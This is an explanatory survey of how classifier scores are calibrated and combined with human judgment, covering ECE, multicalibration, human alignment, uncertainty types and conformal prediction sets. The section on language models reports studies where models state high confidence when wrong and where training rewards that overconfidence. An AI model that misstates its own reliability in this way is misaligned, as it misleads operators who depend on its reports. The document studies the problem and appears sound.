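Harris and colleagues distinguish global reliability, across a whole test set, from the reliability of a single prediction, which is what a clinician with one patient needs. Calibration describes the group of cases that share a score. It applies to an individual patient only as far as that patient resembles the rest of the group, and the clinician may know of a way the patient differs.

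Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose 80% of 100 cases scored 0.62 are positive, as are 60% of 100 cases scored 0.78. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.8, the average score is 0.70 and 70% of cases are positive, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although every score is off by 18 points and the higher-scored group has fewer positives. Narrower bins would reveal this, but they contain fewer cases, so chance produces larger gaps. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 will show an average gap of about 10 points in bins of ten cases, and about 1 point in bins of a thousand. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased for reasons like these. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of cases and the choice of bins.

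Another limitation of the usual ECE for several classes is that it checks only the top-scoring class. Harris and colleagues note that a clinician may also want to use the second and third most likely diagnoses, and a low ECE is no evidence that the scores for those diagnoses are calibrated. Some alternatives check every class or replace the bins with a smooth curve.

All of this assumes that the right label is known. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) observes that standard recalibration methods treat each calibration case as having one certain answer. If seven of ten pathologists call a tissue sample malignant and the calibration set records only the majority view, the ideal score across many such samples is 1.0, which hides the disagreement. A doctor would probably want to know that three of the ten experts dissented. The paper proposes recalibrating against the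 spread of the experts' answers, which requires keeping those answers.

### Calibration for groups and for decisions

Multicalibration, introduced by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a specified list, including groups that overlap. Their algorithm starts with any set of scores and looks for a group and a score level where the score differs from the actual frequency by more than a set tolerance. It moves those scores to match the frequency and repeats until no listed group has such a gap. In the example above, it would move group A's patients from 0.7 to 0.8 and group B's to 0.6. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the algorithm eventually stops and loses almost no accuracy, because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities.

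Multicalibration can cover a long list of groups, but the classifier's input must identify them. If the record omits whether patients take their tablets, multicalibration cannot separate those who do from those who don't. The cases an operator is inclined to override also form a group, and the classifier may be badly calibrated on them because the operator is reacting to something outside the input.

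The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. Estimating a share near 70% to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence, requires about 320 cases. Ten score levels in each of twenty separate groups would require roughly 64,000, and many hospitals have far fewer confirmed diagnoses for one disease. Overlapping groups can share some data, but *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, halving the error of a multicalibrated predictor requires about eight times as many cases, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. The factor stays at four for a short, fixed list of groups, but even ten yes-or-no characteristics divide patients into as many as 1,024 combinations.

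Even checking calibration takes many cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that halving the margin within which the calibration error is measured requires at least four times as many cases, even for a predictor that gives every case the same score. Incomplete or indirect labels, which cost less to collect, may help. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports experiments in which such labels improved calibration across groups, including for models trained on full labels.

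Decision calibration is a weaker requirement. The average loss an operator would predict from the scores must match the average loss they actually incur, for each of a stated set of costs and the decisions that follow from them. In the earlier example of 200 cases with scores of 0.62 and 0.78, an operator whose threshold is 50% acts on all of them, expects 60 false alarms (38 + 22) and gets 60, so the scores are good enough for this operator. An operator whose threshold is 70% acts only on the cases scored 0.78 and expects 22 false alarms, but gets 40 because only 60% of those cases are positive. This operator also ignores the cases scored 0.62, of which 80% are positive.

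Checking one threshold needs only two averages, one for the cases above it and one for the cases below, so a few hundred outcomes may be enough. But the check covers only the costs listed in advance, so a hospital that later decides a miss is twice as bad as it thought has to check again. Multicalibration gives broader protection. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) explains that, for each of many different cost functions, a multicalibrated predictor can do about as well as the best rule for that function in a given collection. For an organisation with one settled decision and few confirmed outcomes, the narrower check seems the better place to start.

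### Image classifiers since 2017

Many people still assume that neural networks are overconfident, largely because of a 2017 study by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues. They compared a small network from 1998, whose average score closely matched its accuracy, with much deeper networks from around 2017. Larger networks were more accurate but also more overconfident. One deep network, which sorted small photographs into 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%.

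That trend had ended by 2021, when Minderer and colleagues found that several of the newest and most accurate image models were also well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found the opposite fault in a later generation of models, whose scores were too low. On ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, a network called ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its low scores gave it an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016.

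Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable, but this depends on the decision. An underconfident classifier pulls low scores up as well as high scores down. A patient with a 5% chance of disease might receive a score of 12%, and a doctor who treats patients scoring above 10% would then treat that patient unnecessarily.

The ImageNet results also did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. On these images, ConvNeXt and an older network of the same broad type were the best calibrated. Recalibration worked about as well on the skin photographs as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three image types. The more complex methods, which had performed best on ImageNet, were less dependable than temperature scaling. Recalibration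 can do harm when the images in use differ greatly from the calibration set. An operator therefore can't infer from a model's age, size or reputation whether its scores are too high or too low.

### Language models used as classifiers

A general-purpose language model becomes a classifier when someone gives it a document, such as a security alert, and asks it to choose from a list of labels. Software can obtain a score by reading the probability that the model gives to the label's token (a word or part of a word), asking the model to state its confidence, or asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree.

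*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 language models with publicly available weights. To measure token probabilities, the researchers asked each model to answer with a single letter from A to D. Models that had only learned to predict text were often reasonably calibrated. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, usually made calibration worse. Many tuned models, though not Mistral's, put almost all the probability on one letter whether or not it was right.

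Results for models trained to reason at length before answering varied by developer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their written reasoning. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was as good as before tuning or better. The probabilities became concentrated on one option in gpt-oss and Magistral, which settled on an answer early. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training caused this, but they had no access to the developers' methods.

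Such a collapse may not show up in ECE. If a model is right on 90% of questions and, like the base-rate forecaster, gives every answer a score of about 0.9, its ECE is close to zero, but the scores don't help an operator find the wrong answers. Recalibration doesn't help, because it can only rescale differences that remain in the scores. A histogram of the scores would reveal the problem.

Stated confidence did little better in these tests. The instruction-tuned models used a handful of high values, which had no visible relation to whether the answers were right. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025 and found that they often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong. Reasoning for longer made them even more confident in their wrong answers. Having a model look for flaws in the earlier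 reasoning and then rate the answer again improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may behave differently. Many commercial models still do not provide token probabilities, and stated confidence is then the easiest score to obtain.

Agreement across repeated answers was the only approach Müller and colleagues found to be well calibrated. They sampled ten responses to each question and scored an answer by the share of responses that reached it, so eight out of ten gave 0.8. The scores were well calibrated even on hard problems that needed many steps. This approach takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. A model that misreads one kind of log entry could call an intrusion harmless in all ten answers. The tests used questions with definite answers, but security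 alerts and medical notes are often more ambiguous, so operators need to check the score on their own cases before reading it as a probability.

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only right answers, so a lucky guess gets as much reward as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt gets none. The new method subtracts a Brier penalty based on the model's stated confidence. If a model has a 50% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.45 when it states 95% confidence but only 0.25 when it states 50%. A model that is right more often still gets a higher reward, so the method does not encourage giving up accuracy for calibration.

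In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the method reduced calibration error with no loss of accuracy. The largest reduction was 90%, but the typical one was smaller. The tests included six sets of questions on which the model had not trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the same model's calibration worse. The experiment shows that overconfidence in stated scores comes at least partly from what developers choose to reward.

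## Combining a calibrated score with the operator's own judgment

If the score is all an operator knows about a case, calibration is enough, because the operator can do no better than compare the score with a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error would be. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman observed in a 2024 blog post that this is nearly true by definition, but leaves out whatever else an expert knows. A doctor who has examined the patient already has a view of the chance of disease when she sees the score, and she has to combine the two.

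The natural way for a doctor to combine the score with her own judgment is to become more willing to act as either the score or her own confidence rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call such a rule monotone and assume that a rational operator follows one. They prove that it can fail even when the score is perfectly calibrated.

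### When a higher score deserves less weight

Suppose a doctor has 800 patients, half with a score of 0.4 and half with a score of 0.6. Before seeing each score, she notes whether she is confident or doubtful that the patient has the disease. The table shows how many patients turn out to have it.

| | Doctor confident | Doctor doubtful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.4 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 300 (27%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
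| Score 0.6 | 210 of 300 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| All | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's confidence is also a good guide. Suppose treatment is risky enough that a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, so treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 75%. The only patients above that threshold are the 100 with the *lower* score about whom the doctor is confident. If she treats them, she will naturally also treat the patients with the higher score about whom she is confident, but only 70% of those have the disease.

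Counting a miss as one unit of harm and a false alarm as three, the main options compare as follows.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Treat if confident and the score is 0.6 | 90 | 190 | 460 |
| Treat whenever confident | 110 | 110 | 440 |
| Treat if confident and the score is 0.4 | 20 | 320 | 380 |

Only the last rule does better than treating nobody, and it is not monotone. The remaining monotone rules, which also treat some doubtful cases, do worse than any of these. A doctor who insists that a higher score must always favor treatment therefore can't do better than treating nobody, which ignores both the score and her own judgment.

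Such a pattern could arise if the classifier uses the patient's blood tests, while the doctor sees the same tests and also examines the patient. When the tests look bad, much of her confidence comes from the tests, which the score already reflects. When they look mild, she is confident only if the examination turned up something striking, which is new information. Her confidence is therefore more informative when the score is lower. This can happen even if the score is calibrated, because calibration averages over the cases where she is confident and the cases where she is not.

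A better classifier would not necessarily help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can occur even when the score is the exact probability of disease given everything in the classifier's input. Their theorem establishes that infinitely many such situations exist, but not how common they are in practice. The loss can also be small, as it is here (400 units against 380). The doctor has all the information she needs, and could pick out the right 100 patients if someone showed her the first table.

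### Human alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez give the name human alignment to the property that the example lacks. Let h be the operator's confidence before seeing the score, and b the score. The scores are aligned with the operator if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′).

Under this condition, the true chance of a positive never falls as the score and the operator's confidence rise. The example breaks the condition only among the patients the doctor is confident about, where the share with the disease falls from 80% to 70% as the score rises. The maximum alignment error is the largest such fall, here 0.10.

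When alignment is perfect, some monotone rule is the best possible rule. When the maximum error is α, some monotone rule comes within

α × (C_FN + 1.5 × C_FP)

of the best, per case, where C_FN is the cost of a miss and C_FP that of a false alarm. In the example this is 0.10 × (1 + 4.5), or 0.55 units per patient, which makes 440 units for all 800. The actual shortfall was 20. The guarantee holds, but it is too loose to estimate what misalignment costs a particular hospital.

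Alignment concerns only the order of the chances, so scores can be aligned and still all be too high. One way to get both alignment and calibration is multicalibration (calibration within each of several groups), with the operator's levels of confidence as the groups. In the example, the system would replace the score of 0.4 with 0.80 for patients the doctor is confident about and 0.27 for the rest. It would replace 0.6 with 0.70 and 0.30 for the same two groups. Each new score equals the share of positives among patients with that score and that level of confidence, so a higher score can no longer go with a lower share. The doctor can then treat the right 100 patients by treating everyone whose new score is above 0.75.

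The doctor has to record her own judgment first, because the system uses it to compute the score. The score already includes that judgment, so if she raises the score because she feels confident, she counts her confidence twice. She should depart from the score only for reasons that her confidence rating did not capture.

The records needed are also hard to collect. Each case must have a confidence rating made before the score appeared and an outcome confirmed later. If estimating each share again takes about 320 cases, four levels of confidence and five score bins would require 6,400 cases, even if they were spread evenly. If the doctor used her highest rating for only 5% of patients, she would need 32,000 patients to get the 1,600 required at that level. Pooling several doctors' records would be quicker, but doctors may mean different things by the same rating, and the scores might then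 suit none of them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that methods designed for alignment could manage with less data.

### Does alignment improve decisions?

The first evidence came from an existing dataset in which 471 Americans judged the period of a painting, whether a comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, or whether a person in census data had a high income. Each participant answered before and after seeing an AI's score. Participants raised their confidence in a positive answer more when the score was higher, whatever they had thought at first. This supports the assumption that people follow monotone rules.

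People with AI advice separated positives from negatives better than the AI alone in only one of the four tasks, recognising cities, where alignment was best. That fits the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and the other results fit less well. The maximum alignment error was much larger for the census records (0.30) than for the paintings (0.06), yet people with advice almost matched the AI on the census records and did much worse than it on the paintings.

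A proper test has to vary alignment within a single task. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports such a test, using an online card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant saw 21 cards from the pile, estimated the chance that the drawn card was red and guessed its colour. The participant then saw the AI's score for red and could revise the guess.

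Each score applied to two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer by the same number, so the score was calibrated by construction. The researchers controlled alignment by changing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the game tended to show too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other, so people were often less confident of red when red was more likely. A second group saw a fair sample, and a third saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the piles.

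| Group | Cards shown | Scores | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least aligned | Misleading | Original | 0.20 |
| Fair sample | Unbiased | Original | 0.06 |
| Exaggerated | Biased towards the truth | Original | 0.10 |
| Realigned | Misleading | Multicalibrated | 0.12 |

Among people whose first guess was not the more likely colour, those in the second and third groups switched to it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. The fourth group played with the same misleading cards as the first, but the researchers had multicalibrated the scores using games played by 302 other people. This group chose the more likely colour only 2 percentage points more often than the least aligned group. The evidence for that gain was strong only among people whose first guess had been right, who were slightly less likely to change it.

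The 2-point gain is the better guide to what a developer could achieve by realigning scores, because the scores were the only planned difference between the first and fourth groups. The groups that differed by 15 points had also seen different cards, and bad evidence can harm a decision in ways other than through alignment. Comparing only people with the same kind of first guess only partly solves this problem. The theorem cannot explain the 15 points either, because the best monotone rule would have been almost as accurate in the least aligned group as in the others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that more calibration data or finer bins would produce a larger gain, but they have not yet tested this.

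### Learning from experience

Alignment could also make good rules easier for operators to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total benefit a learner loses by not using the best rule from the start.

Suppose an operator has four levels of confidence and the classifier gives 100 different scores. Without alignment, what the operator learns about one of the 400 combinations may be no help with another. In the worst case, regret over T decisions then grows at least in proportion to √(400 × T), whatever method the learner uses. With perfect alignment, the operator needs to find only four cut-offs, one for each level of confidence, and act when the score is above the cut-off for that level. Every case at a given level helps to locate its cut-off. One method's regret then grows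 no faster than √(4 × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of different scores. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, this is about a tenth of the regret without alignment.

On the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, computer programs that assumed a cut-off for each level of confidence learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the census task, where the share of positives did not rise steadily with the score. An organisation would therefore want to check its own records for such reversals before teaching staff to use cut-offs.

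The learners in these tests were programs that were told the right answer after every case, whatever they had decided. A bank that refuses a loan never sees whether the customer would have repaid it, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave that harder problem open. Human learners may also be much slower. Physicians who got immediate feedback on sixty patients still rated a drug as more effective for the patients with a meaningless AI label.

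### How people respond to confidence

The theory assumes that operators pay attention to scores and interpret them sensibly. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how expressed confidence affected 184 people, who each solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and a statement that the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with advice they classed as calibrated and by 2 points with miscalibrated advice.

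The size of this difference depends on an unusual definition of calibration. Fregosi and colleagues called a piece of advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated in the opposite cases. But calibration is a property of many cases together. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 20% of the cases it scores at 0.8, and under the study's definition those errors would count as miscalibrated advice.

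The experiment varied something closer to discrimination than to calibration. Following confident advice and distrusting hesitant advice was always right on the eight "calibrated" puzzles and always wrong on the seven "miscalibrated" ones. The results show that people follow expressed confidence and that this helps when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They do not show how much people would gain from recalibrating a real classifier, which would still make some confident errors. Every participant also saw both kinds of advice mixed together and in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may account for part of the difference, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge.

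Another of their results bears on whether operators can tell useful advice from advice that merely sounds good. On a four-point scale of usefulness, participants rated highly confident advice at 2.48 and slightly confident advice at 1.87. They rated "calibrated" advice at 2.21 and "miscalibrated" advice at 2.09, a much smaller difference, although one had helped them ten times as much as the other.

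In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) recalibrated a real model. In one experiment, 150 people saw a neural network's rain forecast and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people playing loan officers read a borrower's details, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, and could change the rating after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people's ratings followed the recalibrated scores about as closely as they followed the original ones.

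The researchers also tried a correction based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh risks, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the values that Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% has the effect of about 79%, and a stated 10% has the effect of about 17%. To offset this, they displayed a true chance of 79% as roughly 90%. In both experiments, participants' ratings followed the model more closely with these adjusted scores than with the plain recalibrated ones. Their stated trust in the model did not differ detectably between any of these versions. A control group that saw similar adjusted scores followed by random outcomes agreed with the model less, so showing more extreme scores was not enough by itself to produce the closer agreement.

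However, agreement with the model is a doubtful measure of success. Nizri and colleagues measured how strongly each person's ratings correlated with the predictions, not how good the decisions were. Someone who sensibly cancels whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30% will give the same rating at 40% and at 90%, which lowers the correlation. A loan officer who notices something the model doesn't account for will also agree with its predictions less. With only 30 or 35 people seeing each version, the experiments could have missed a modest effect of recalibration.

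### Learning caution from a classifier

Combining a classifier's score with an operator's judgment works better if the operator's confidence matches their accuracy, and novices are often far too certain. In an experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher.

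The participants judged 100 cells and saw the true answer after each one. They then judged 100 more with the output of a neural network that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they were tested without the network or any feedback. One group had seen the network's original scores, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate model because the developers had trained it on people's probability judgments. A second group had seen recalibrated scores, and a third had seen only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

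Only the group that saw the cautious scores became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. The well-calibrated scores had no such effect, probably because most were too extreme for overconfident novices to learn caution from them. A calibrated model that is right 94% of the time must give scores near 0% or 100% in most cases, and after recalibration more than 80% of this model's scores were at most 10% or at least 90%.

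The first group learned to be less certain in general. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in every group, and there was no clear sign that those who had seen the cautious scores became better at telling difficult cells from easy ones. This general shift brings an overconfident novice's stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy, but it does not help anyone decide which of two equally confident judgments to doubt. Participants took the final test in the same session and without the AI, so the experiment provides no evidence about lasting effects or decisions made with a score on the screen. Underconfident trainees might well need the opposite treatment.

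### Whether a display may depart from the best estimate

The prospect-theory correction and the cautious blood-cell scores both worked by showing people a number other than the best estimate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had already made the general case for this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. People changed their answer, or their confidence in it, only about half the time after seeing advice, so the researchers looked for a way to display the advice that would influence people more effectively. Using data from earlier participants, they trained one model to predict whether a person would react to the advice and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the transformation of the scores that would give the best final answers.

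The transformation takes the logarithm of the odds in favour of the AI's label, multiplies it by one number and adds a second. It never changes the label. If both numbers are 1, a score of 0.6 appears as 0.80 and a score of 0.9 as 0.96. The version the search produced also made the AI look considerably more confident than it was.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested this version on the painting, city, sarcasm and census tasks, with 50 new American participants per task. Half of them saw the exaggerated scores. The researchers repeated the painting and city tasks with British participants, whose final accuracy was 5 points higher with exaggeration. The improvement was statistically significant in the combined American and British data.

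The advice was usually better than the people receiving it, as the baseline figures show.

| Task | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 64% | 90% |
| Cities | 71% | 87% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 78% |
| Census | 70% | 78% |

In these conditions, almost anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their accuracy, and the gains were larger in the two tasks where the AI was strongest. The same change could make an operator less accurate if that operator already accepts too much advice or has information that the classifier lacks. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test experts, that people might adapt to an exaggerated display over time, and that the method can mislead users. They say the method is not ready for practical use.

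Fregosi and colleagues object that distorted confidence could make people accept errors shown with high confidence and dismiss correct advice shown with low confidence. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because its "miscalibrated" advice had high confidence when it was wrong and low confidence when it was right. Vodrahalli and colleagues' transformation keeps the scores in order but makes the differences between them harder to see. In the illustration above, scores 30 points apart end up 16 points apart, which makes a doubtful output look much more like a safe one.

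A more serious objection is that exaggeration harms operators who read the numbers correctly. Suppose again that a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, so the threshold for acting is 75%. Of 100 cases with a true score of 0.6, 60 are positive and 40 are negative. Ignoring them all causes 60 misses, or 60 units of harm. But an operator who sees 0.80 and believes it will act on all 100, causing 40 false alarms, or 120 units. A colleague who discounts the AI's scores might be better off with the same display. Developers could fit the transformation to the relative harm of the two errors, as Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest, or even to an individual, but they would have to refit it whenever that harm or the person's habits changed.

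The proposals also conflict. Vodrahalli and colleagues improved immediate decisions by making the AI look more certain, whereas the blood-cell researchers improved people's later judgments with scores that looked less certain than the model's record justified. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* sensibly concludes that the calibrated probability should remain available and be accurately disclosed, and that any altered signal should be explicit and have a stated purpose. A hospital could, for example, use cautious scores in training exercises, tell trainees that it has done so, and show the best estimate when a patient's treatment depends on it.

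Realigning scores to an operator's confidence raises no such conflict. It also changes the displayed number, but the new number is a better estimate because it uses the operator's judgment as well as the classifier's input. The other adjustments add no information about the case and work only by influencing the operator. The experiments don't show whether they would still work if operators knew the numbers had been altered for that purpose.

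## Kinds of uncertainty and ways to report them

A single score, however well calibrated, cannot show why a classification is uncertain. The input may fit two classes equally well, or the training data may have contained too few similar cases. These two causes require different responses from the operator.

### Two reasons for a score of 0.5

Suppose an image analyst receives two images that the classifier scores 0.5 for "tank". The first shows a vehicle through thick haze. The training data had hundreds of equally hazy images of vehicles with the same outline, half of them tanks. The second is a sharp image of a bridge-laying vehicle, a type missing from the training data. The classifier has only the labels "tank" and "truck", so it has to divide the score between them.

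The score of 0.5 for the hazy image is a real frequency, so the analyst can compare it with the threshold for acting, or look for a different kind of information, such as a radar image. Adding more hazy photographs to the training collection would not help. The bridge layer's 0.5 does not correspond to any frequency, so the analyst should set it aside and rely on other knowledge or ask a specialist. The analyst should also send the image to the developers, because more training examples of that vehicle would help.

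Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data or too simple a model. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares aleatoric uncertainty to several doctors who all feel too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic uncertainty to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

An unfamiliar case may score far from 0.5. Heiss and colleagues note that neural networks tend to stay overconfident far from their training data, so the bridge layer could have scored 0.97. Ordinary recalibration cannot fix this, because it changes every score of 0.97 in the same way, whether or not the case is familiar.

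An "uncertainty" flag may give no information beyond the score. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated a display for security analysts that marks an alert as highly uncertain when its calibrated score is between 0.45 and 0.55. Such a flag cannot separate an ambiguous alert from an unfamiliar one. As a precaution, their system also escalates highly uncertain alerts that score below the threshold for acting, but this rule never applies. They count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 0.09, and every highly uncertain alert scores at least 0.45.

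### Estimating epistemic uncertainty from disagreement

A common way to detect unfamiliar cases is to train several models for the same task, starting each from different random weights. Where training examples are plentiful, they push all the models towards similar scores. Where examples are scarce, the models are freer to differ. Five models might score the two images like this:

| Image | Scores for "tank" | Average score |
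|---|---|---|
| Hazy vehicle | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Bridge layer | 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.50 |

One way to put numbers on the difference uses the quantity p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. For any group of models,

p(1 − p) for the average score = average of each model's p(1 − p) + variance of the scores.

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is 0.25 for both images. The average on the right estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance estimates the epistemic part. For the hazy vehicle, the variance is only 0.0002, so almost all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the bridge layer, the aleatoric part is 0.105 and the epistemic part is 0.145.

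Uncertainty estimates based on disagreement among models depend heavily on how developers train the models. Heiss and colleagues point out that some experts recommend training each model on a different random sample of the data, which increases disagreement, while others recommend training every model on all the data, which reduces it. Settings such as the learning rate also affect disagreement, but developers usually choose them without considering this. In a constructed example, the models disagreed more where data were scarce, but not enough to prevent overconfidence there. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a case is familiar.

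*JUCAL* proposes adjusting the two parts of the uncertainty separately. One number rescales each model's scores, and another stretches or shrinks the disagreement between models. On text-classification tasks, this reduced a standard measure of error in the probabilities by up to 15% compared with existing methods. Developers choose both numbers by testing them on labelled cases, so if few of those cases are unfamiliar, the tests give little information about how much to adjust the disagreement.

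The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can also shift with the model's inputs. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, so the uncertainty looks irreducible, but adding the location would remove much of it. "Aleatoric" therefore means irreducible given the classifier's inputs, and an operator with other information may be able to resolve the case.

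### Do people treat the two kinds differently?

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, used house prices to test whether the source of an AI's uncertainty affects how much people rely on its advice. Participants estimated a price, saw a range suggested by a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimate. In the first experiment, half of the 80 participants were told that the width of the range reflected natural variation in prices, and half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. Both groups relied on the AI less as the range widened, with no significant difference between them.

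In the second experiment, 80 other people saw either the range alone or the range with separate ratings for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance on the AI was about the same with and without the ratings. People who saw the ratings relied less on the AI as either kind of uncertainty rose, by similar amounts for each. They moved 88% of the way towards the AI's estimate when both ratings were very low and 18% of the way when both were very high.

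Treating the two alike is probably a mistake. If prices vary widely among apparently identical flats, a person with the same information faces the same variation, so a wide range is no reason for them to prefer their own guess. Gaps in the AI's knowledge are a better reason, at least for someone who knows that kind of flat. All the participants included in the analysis had passed comprehension checks, so explaining the distinction was not enough to make them use it. But the groups were small, and an experienced estate agent might respond differently. Operators may find a direct message such as "few similar vehicles in training" more useful than a rating of epistemic uncertainty.

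### Building a prediction set

Another way to report uncertainty is to give a prediction set, a list of possible labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, called its coverage. The usual method, split conformal prediction, works with any classifier, even one whose scores are badly calibrated.

Suppose a clinic wants sets of possible diagnoses that include the right one for 90% of skin photographs, and it has 99 photographs with confirmed diagnoses that the developers did not use in training.

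1. For each of the 99 photographs, the software takes the classifier's score for the *true* diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. The result is the nonconformity score, which is high when the classifier gave the right answer a low score.

2. It sorts the 99 nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and takes number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as the cut-off. Suppose the 90th smallest is 0.82.

3. For a new patient, it computes 1 minus the score for every possible diagnosis and keeps those at or below the cut-off.

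| Diagnosis | Score | 1 − score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Melanoma | 0.31 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Age spot | 0.19 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Wart | 0.04 | 0.96 | No |

The doctor sees a set of three diagnoses. Another patient, with scores of 0.88 for a harmless mole and 0.10 for melanoma, would get a set containing only "harmless mole".

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method works. Nobody knows the new patient's true diagnosis yet, but it has a nonconformity score that can be ranked in principle with the other 99. If the new patient comes from the same population, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100, and whenever it is, the set contains the true diagnosis.

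### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over patients. Hullman and colleagues note that published work sometimes wrongly describes it as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. No method can guarantee 90% for each patient without further assumptions about the data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have melanoma. The sets could leave out melanoma for 30 of those 50 and still meet the 90% target, as long as they contained the right diagnosis for 880 of the other 950.

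A developer can protect rare diagnoses by calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, but this requires enough confirmed cases of each. At a 10% error rate, a diagnosis with fewer than nine calibration cases has no usable cut-off, because the required rank is higher than the number of cases, so the software must include that diagnosis in every set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) demonstrates the problem in plant identification, where one collection covers 1,081 species, many with only a handful of photographs. Standard sets are short but often miss rare species, while separate cut-offs produce sets too long to check. One compromise in the paper divides each label's score by how common the label is, which makes rare species more likely to be included.

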